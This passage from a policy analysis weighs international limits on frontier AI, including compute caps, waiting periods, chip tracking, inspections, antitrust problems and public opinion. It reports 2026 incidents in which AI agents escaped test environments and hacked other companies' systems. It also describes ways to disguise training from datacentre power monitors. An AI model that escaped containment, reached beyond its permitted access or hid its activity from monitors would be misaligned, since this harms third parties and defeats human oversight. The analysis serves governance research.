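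The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that a cap alone would not stop progress, because developers would still find better training data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which would make their ban more effective but also more expensive.

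A delay between model generations would cost much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a law that would include such a delay. Under the proposal, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. This rule alone would not stop the company from selling the new model in the meantime.

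Each wait would set research back by less than its full length, because people and older models would keep working. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a company that waited 90 days to use it would lose about 45 days of progress. These losses would add up over several generations of models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait before using each improvement, starting in January 2027. In the model, these waits delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. They are probably also too high for Amodei's version, which would apply only to significantly stronger models.

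Governments could also ban particular uses, such as mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, without restricting the models themselves. The table compares the four limits, and its entries are judgements.

| Limit | What users would keep | Main cost | Who would bear most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Existing models | The benefits of much stronger models, perhaps for decades | Developers, their investors and people whom those models would have helped |
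| Cap on training compute | Existing models, and smaller or more efficient new ones | Gains that depend on larger training runs | Developers, chip makers and owners of large data centres |
| Waiting period | Existing models, and new ones with some delay | A few months of progress | The developers with the strongest models |
| Ban on particular uses | The same models for every other purpose | The banned use | Armies or agencies that want it, and their suppliers |

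### Are existing models a good enough substitute?

Armies gave up little when blinding lasers were banned because they could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy. Under limits on frontier AI, existing models could likewise keep providing everything people get from AI today. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to preserve access to current applications. Nobody would have to destroy products already in use, whereas parties to the landmine treaty had to destroy their stocks.

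Existing models are already useful enough to make this argument serious. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Much commercial use may not depend on frontier models. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, describes a "long tail" of small custom models spreading through businesses (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

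Slower development would be an even closer substitute, since users would get the same models, only later. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on safety research.

But people value frontier AI largely for what the next models might do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and mention scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures,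 more people would die if AI were delayed by even a few months.

Investors are also paying for what future models might earn. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic spoke of a total market worth $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. That figure is a sales pitch, but companies could hardly earn so much from existing models alone.

Governments would find it harder than ordinary users to make do with existing models, because they have rivals. A hospital can keep using an old model whatever other hospitals do, but a country defending its computer networks may need a model as good as the attacker's. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set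 up an emergency review group. Governments that expect more discoveries of this kind will be reluctant to stop developing new models unless their rivals stop too.

Bans on particular uses can also meet resistance from the military. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected, and nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers in 1995, which few senior officers wanted, but it penalised Anthropic to keep these uses of AI available.

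CFC substitutes were good enough for a ban once people expected them to meet most needs in time. By that standard, existing AI models are nearly good enough substitutes for a waiting period, but not for a long ban on superintelligence, unless governments decide that superintelligence would do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful capabilities and the American lead, and would cost industry and financial markets money. They consider these losses small because they think the alternative could be extinction. The two sides therefore weigh the losses differently partly because they disagree about the risk.

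Setting an end date might make a ban more acceptable. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when it was safe to relax the limits. But companies that expected the limits to end could spend that period preparing to expand as soon as the limits were lifted.

### Few developers and few chip suppliers

A few companies train the most capable models, and the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are among their competitors. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

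In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical assets are much easier for regulators to govern than knowledge or software. AI would suit international controls like those on nuclear technology if it posed serious risks, needed substantial resources and depended on equipment that governments could monitor. If it were dangerous but easy to obtain, the governance of genetic engineering would be a better model.

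Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, but the finished model is a computer file. Developers of open-weight models publish that file for anyone to download and modify, and no later rule can recall the copies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Weaker developers can also catch up through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models.

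Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A country that had the chips could build a new data centre quickly. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, which would use the output of a large power station, is due to take twelve.

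China's main obstacle to building frontier AI is its supply of advanced chips. In January 2026 Amodei said China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The countries that control the chip supply could therefore put pressure on countries that refused to join an agreement limiting frontier AI, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties did by restricting trade in CFCs. That pressure would weaken as China learned to make its own chips.

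Even a modest American slowdown would use up much of the country's lead over China. If Lifland's delay of three and a half to five months applied only to American companies, it would take up 50 to 70 per cent of a seven-month lead. The loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no country could sustain without an international agreement.

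### Is AI harder than CFCs?

In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Dlal's post celebrating the Montreal Protocol, one commenter called ozone depletion "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, it had very few plants, and CFCs were easy to replace. According to another comment, AI is concentrated too, in a handful of companies in one country, so a temporary pause "wouldn't actually be that hard".

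The first argument exaggerates how easily companies replaced CFCs, since they made the key advances only after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half. The second is right about the number of companies, but a small number doesn't mean they have little to lose. CFCs were a very small part of DuPont's and Hoechst's business, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides access to their models. Google could stop training frontier models and still earn money from advertising, so the same rule would hurt some competitors much more than others.

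DuPont also expected to profit from replacements for CFCs, but no AI company has a comparable product to sell in place of frontier models. The nearest equivalent would be its existing models. If a cap on training compute spared those, the owners of the largest ones could keep selling products that no newcomer could legally reproduce. But they would lose the growth that investors expect. A waiting period would benefit them less, because every company could keep improving its products.

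### What the companies have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). People could sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, but it placed the need for slower progress "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

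In an essay on 12 September, Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. In January he had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even a substantial slowdown was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. He said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and hacked other companies. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

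Amodei's November essay called for a law that would also require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators embedded in each company. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, Downes (2026) called "evolving limits" a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

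Anthropic has taken some steps alone, but they slow AI only slightly. It delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he admits this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

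Competition makes larger steps by one company unlikely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each player gains by defecting. All of them might prefer a slower race, but a company that slowed alone would lose customers while the others continued. Employees who signed the July statement cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone.

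### Regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 10 per cent at one earning $100 million. Karpf, who wants outsiders to set the rules, adds that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow.

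Lawmakers could avoid much of this burden by exempting companies that don't build frontier models. But safety advocates warn that smaller models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so a wide exemption would leave some of those risks unaddressed.

Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge of regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, whereas a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one lenient national law and protection from lawsuits. The waiting period could also hurt Anthropic more than its competitors if it bound only the company with the strongest new model while others caught up. A rule that compared each company's new model with its own previous one would bind them all. DuPont's example suggests that a company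 can gain from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed.

### The antitrust suit

DuPont could openly seek a rule binding its competitors because governments were negotiating one. AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

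The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' public replies to Amodei amounted to an agreement to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. Their case would be weak if the leaders had only expressed similar opinions, since antitrust law forbids agreements rather than shared views. Amodei had foreseen this problem, writing in September that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them.

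The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Even if the plaintiffs won, the companies could still campaign for a law that slowed all of them. But Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals for such a law have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

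## Could limits on frontier AI be defined and checked?

A law or treaty limiting frontier AI would need a clear rule and a way to detect violations. The laser protocol's rule is clear because it defines blindness by a standard measure of eyesight, and the engineers who design a laser know what it is for. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence.

### Why proposals count compute

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability. Developers also can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a company might build superintelligence by accident. The laser protocol avoids this problem because it covers only weapons designed to blind.

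Scharre and Lamberth argue that an early ban on a new technology is more likely to succeed if it is based on a weapon's purpose, because technical details change. They also note that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", since people disagree about what counts as AI. But a rule based on purpose would not cover superintelligence built by accident, and any company could deny that it was trying to build it. The draft treaty addresses this by presuming that anyone who exceeds its technical limits without permission has that aim.

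The main technical limit is a cap on training compute, counted in operations. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because it is measurable.

### The thresholds in the draft treaty

The table lists the draft's main limits. The unit for comparing hardware is the H100, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

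| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | **Banned** |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | **Banned** |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips together or linking them | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

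By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the limit of 10²⁴ operations. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about five times the limit. People would be able to keep using these models but not retrain them on a large scale.

A developer planning a run of more than 10²² operations would have to submit its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, which could use only techniques on an agreed list. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology.

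Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI. Four include a ban above some amount of training compute, and the amounts vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Governments could at least bargain over such a number, unlike the moral status of an embryo. But nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so governments might all agree on a limit that is too high to prevent one.

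### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would gradually weaken a cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Someone could then train it in about a week on sixteen H100s, without needing permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

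The draft treaty's limits on research address this problem. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that interviews and whistleblowers could reveal much of the forbidden work. The research limits are less clearly defined than the compute limits. The treaty would allow research on medical diagnosis and ban research on better general training methods, for example, but officials would have to decide the cases in between.

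AI models can also do research themselves. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could focus on the training of new ones. Amodei's statement in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development weakens that assumption. Inspectors might now also have to check how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

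### Tracking chips from the factory

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers have to establish both that declared computing follows the rules and that nobody is hiding undeclared computing. Most proposals start with the chips because so few companies can make them. Officials would track each new chip from fabrication through packaging to a declared data centre, and would stop production at any factory where they could not track the chips.

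In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that tracking chips is more effective than searching for undeclared data centres and could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

No international register of AI chips exists yet, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million.

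Chips already sold are the main weakness of this method. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China also has a growing chip industry, which would have to admit foreign monitors.

### Finding data centres

Governments can look for undeclared data centres without the other side's consent, using satellites, customs records and informers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates these methods from inspections, which need access to the site.

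Satellites are best at spotting large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records also help, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw large amounts of power around the clock too.

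The table compares how visible a site is with how quickly it could reach the strictest and loosest of the proposed limits. The times for 10²⁴ operations are from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their maximum speed. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would take a thousand times as long.

| H100s or equivalent | What outsiders could see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
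|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site with its own power lines | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Unusual cooling equipment | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | **12 days** | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | 2,000 years |

The strictest limit is the hardest to enforce, because a site with 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in twelve days and might well escape notice. The same site could not reach 10²⁷ operations in any useful time. A looser limit would therefore require checks only on sites that are hard to hide, but it would permit much stronger models.

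These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could exist in secret, although the largest would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

### Inspecting sites

No treaty yet gives international inspectors access to AI data centres. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100 chips into a declared site, where inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could watch it. Inspectors could also visit suspicious places at short notice. Its appendix has a slower timetable overall, allowing one day to find clusters above 10,000 H100s, 100 days for those above 100, and up to two years for the smallest.

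Nuclear inspectors already do similar work on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Nuclear plants change slowly, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that a government could update the software in a data centre as soon as the inspectors left. Inspectors would therefore have to stay on site or leave instruments behind.

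Governments would probably resist permanent inspection of military and intelligence computers. The draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites, where a government could plausibly run a secret project.

### Confirming what the chips are computing

The same AI chips can train a new model, run an old one for paying customers or do scientific calculations, so inspectors who found a hall full of them would not necessarily have found a violation. AI therefore seems to fall into Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where close inspection exposes too many unrelated secrets. For AI, these would include customers' data and the models themselves, which a thief could copy.

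Measuring electricity use could reveal less of this private information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of a single Nvidia chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software was 97 per cent accurate at identifying whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing other work. They then tried four ways of disguising training. For three of these, an improved version of the software caught at least 99 per cent of the attempts.

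A treaty's inspectors would more likely have a power meter on the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. The simulated meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

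Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only one defeated the detector, by drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small training experiments, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model.

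A day may be too long to wait at the largest sites. Even with that much extra compute, 100,000 H100s could complete the equivalent of a 10²⁴-operation run in about five to ten hours. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

Inspectors can't tell a permitted training run from a banned one with a power meter. To do that, they could rerun part of the declared work and compare the results, or record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data entering and leaving a cluster, to show that its operator ran nothing undeclared. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared work was legal.

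Another proposal is to connect chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, the cables would be fast enough to run a model but too slow to train a large one. Training methods that need less communication between chips would defeat this restriction, so the draft treaty would ban research on some of them.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the chips' data, and sensors such as power meters. All three need substantial research before they can withstand a determined government. The other three, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

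### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from the IAEA, the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification. Their clearest warning is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed more than 50,000 people yet stayed secret for about sixteen years. Whistleblowers might come forward sooner from an AI project, but relying on them alone to enforce a treaty would be a large risk.

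Inspectors can miss things too. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Even when inspectors find a violation, they usually have to leave the response to governments. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria after Syria used chemical weapons. Inspections also depend on continued consent, and Russia withdrew its consent to inspections under the New START treaty in 2022.

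Wasil and colleagues also recommend giving an AI agency enough technical experts to keep its rules up to date. Countries that joined could receive help with safe uses of AI, much as the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Several compare chips to enriched uranium because both are physical materials that governments can control at the source. However, chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a published model that anyone can copy. Private companies lead AI development, and governments share no view of its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

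### Countries outside the treaty

Inspecting a treaty's members does not stop a country that never joined from building frontier AI. Finke imagines such a country obtaining enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data centre. Members would want time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. Since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, compared with the six months required by the landmine treaty. If construction became faster, four months would be too long.

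A member that withdrew could move faster than an outsider, because the draft treaty would let it keep its chips and data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the training limit within hours. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

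Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's hardware. Their main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations.

### How much a hidden violator could gain

The gain from cheating depends on which limit a country breaks, and it could be decisive under a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If they are right that it would be uncontrollable, the violator would lose along with everyone else, but a government that expected to control it would still be tempted to cheat. This ban is therefore more like the ban on biological weapons and the limits on nuclear weapons, where secret violations can be disastrous, than the ban on landmines.

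A single training run slightly above 10²⁴ operations would be less serious, because it would probably produce a model no stronger than the best already in legal use. To gain a decisive advantage, a violator would have to go far beyond the limit or make secret advances in algorithms, and either would take more time and people. This gives inspectors some margin for error, but the margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

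Amodei's proposed waiting period needs less strict checks because a company that secretly skipped it would gain at most a few months. That could matter in a close race, especially if AI were rapidly improving itself, but other companies would usually have time to respond.

### The case for partial checks

Some researchers think some useful limits may not need intrusive verification. Scharre and Lamberth note that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using gas had no formal inspections. They also credit the United States and the Soviet Union with tacit restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. For military AI, they suggest rules about things rivals can see, such as how an uncrewed ship behaves near other vessels. Some of the works Hatz reviewed recommend openness, shared norms and contacts between experts where verification is too difficult.

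Governments could also start with the activities they can monitor. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. A first AI treaty could similarly cover only training runs that need very large data centres, and governments could lower the size threshold as detection improved. Until then, the treaty would leave out smaller runs that might become dangerous as algorithms improve.

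Tacit restraint is harder to apply to secret AI training than to weapons used in battle. An army attacked with gas knows about it and can retaliate, but a training run has no immediate victims. Scharre and Lamberth say that restraint based on reciprocity requires states to have some way of observing one another, but they would see little of a small data centre in an ordinary building.

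## Is the threat from frontier AI salient enough, and where could rules be agreed?

Inspecting data centres would be expensive and intrusive, so governments are unlikely to agree to it unless the threat feels urgent. Most Americans already worry about AI. But salience also includes visible harm to identifiable people and shocks that change officials' minds, and past bans depended on these at least as much as on public worry.

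A technology can have one of these without the others. Landmines had thousands of identifiable victims, but no single event set off the campaign against them. The ozone hole put regulation back on the agenda even though it had no identifiable victims, since nobody can trace a particular skin cancer to CFCs. Few people had heard of blinding lasers when the Pentagon changed its policy. Human cloning alarmed people everywhere, but this did not lead to a global treaty.

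### What Americans told pollsters

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited respondents. In each, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the gap depended on the answers available. When Pew let people choose "equally concerned and excited", 9 per cent chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34 per cent chose good.

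Two surveys from late September 2026 asked about the speed and danger of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on one by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last row of the table comes from a separate AP-NORC survey about the midterm elections, reported in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). That article also gives Quinnipiac's sample size.

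| Pollster | Dates and sample (2026) | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June; 3,488 adults | Whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned, 37% equally, 9% more excited | Roser |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the United States is developing too fast or too slowly | **64% too fast**, 8% too slowly | Labow |
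| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | **38% very, 35% somewhat** | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AP-NORC | 8–12 October; 1,119 adults | Which issues are among the most important for their vote | 85% the economy, **35% AI** | EconoTimes |

The question about survival doesn't measure how many people expect a catastrophe, because someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it. When asked to choose, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

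Limits on AI were nonetheless popular. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

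Most of this worry is older than the incidents of 2026. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. In March, 55 per cent of people told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, 53 per cent said so. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, but YouGov surveys people who volunteer for its panel, a method that Roser excluded as unreliable.

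### AI's place among voters' priorities

People can want slower AI and still vote on other issues. In the October survey, AI came far behind the cost of living (84 per cent), health care (69 per cent) and the war in Iran (64 per cent). Respondents could name several issues, which raises the figures for minor ones. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which asked for a single top issue on election day, about four in ten voters chose the economy, about three in ten chose the state of democracy, and about three in ten chose something else.

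Senior congressional staff had expected this. In Punchbowl News' spring survey of them, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 per cent thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, against 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. Some may have changed their minds since the summer's incidents.

Neither party has an obvious electoral reason to take the lead. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A party could try to win over that last group, but most of those voters care more about prices.

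Data centres provoke stronger feelings. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten adults opposed having one built locally, and 48 per cent of all adults were strongly opposed. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told reporters that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Local opposition can delay construction and raise its cost, but a company can often satisfy opponents by building somewhere else. Such opposition gives Congress little guidance on what the AI models run in data centres should be allowed to do.

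### The escapes of 2026

The closest thing to a warning event so far is a series of incidents in which AI agents left companies' closed test environments. OpenAI's agents did so in July and hacked other companies. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents left test environments and entered other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026.

OpenAI responded with two pauses. In August it announced that it would suspend some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including training without live internet access and a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Both pauses were voluntary and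 covered only one company, which also decided when to end them.

Governments have responded more slowly. The White House obtained a voluntary accord from the companies on 29 September. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and members of Congress drafted bills. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), President Trump resisted calls to slow development because he feared China would gain an advantage.

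Like the ozone hole, the escapes gave experts evidence of a danger before it had done great harm. But British scientists with no commercial interest in the matter discovered the ozone hole, and others could measure it when it returned each spring. The public learned of the escapes largely from the companies responsible, which could then fix the particular fault and report the fix, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the underlying danger has shrunk.

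The contrast with landmines is greater. The reported victims of the escapes were companies, so campaigners had no one like Tun Channareth to bring to a conference. AI has identifiable victims elsewhere, including teenagers whose families blame chatbots for their suicides. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law was a quick response to a vivid harm, but it placed no limit on building stronger models.

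### Would a worse event bring a ban?

Past disasters give some reason to expect rapid action. Bennett found that most successful arms control treaties followed a disaster or an urgent threat. Governments also moved quickly after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, they adopted two conventions, one on giving other countries early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it. The early notice convention took effect that October.

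A serious AI incident could have a similar effect because much of the political groundwork already exists. Most voters favour safety standards, several company leaders have asked for regulation, and draft bills are circulating in Congress. An incident that killed people would also connect the public's worry to identifiable victims and a specific event. On this view, the escapes of 2026 changed little only because they were too mild.

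Chernobyl also supports the opposite argument. Governments agreed quickly on duties to inform and assist, which placed little burden on them, but left the technology to national regulators. Neither convention required a country to close a reactor or build a safer one. He Jiankui's experiment had even less effect internationally. It led to a new criminal law in China, but no government opened treaty talks.

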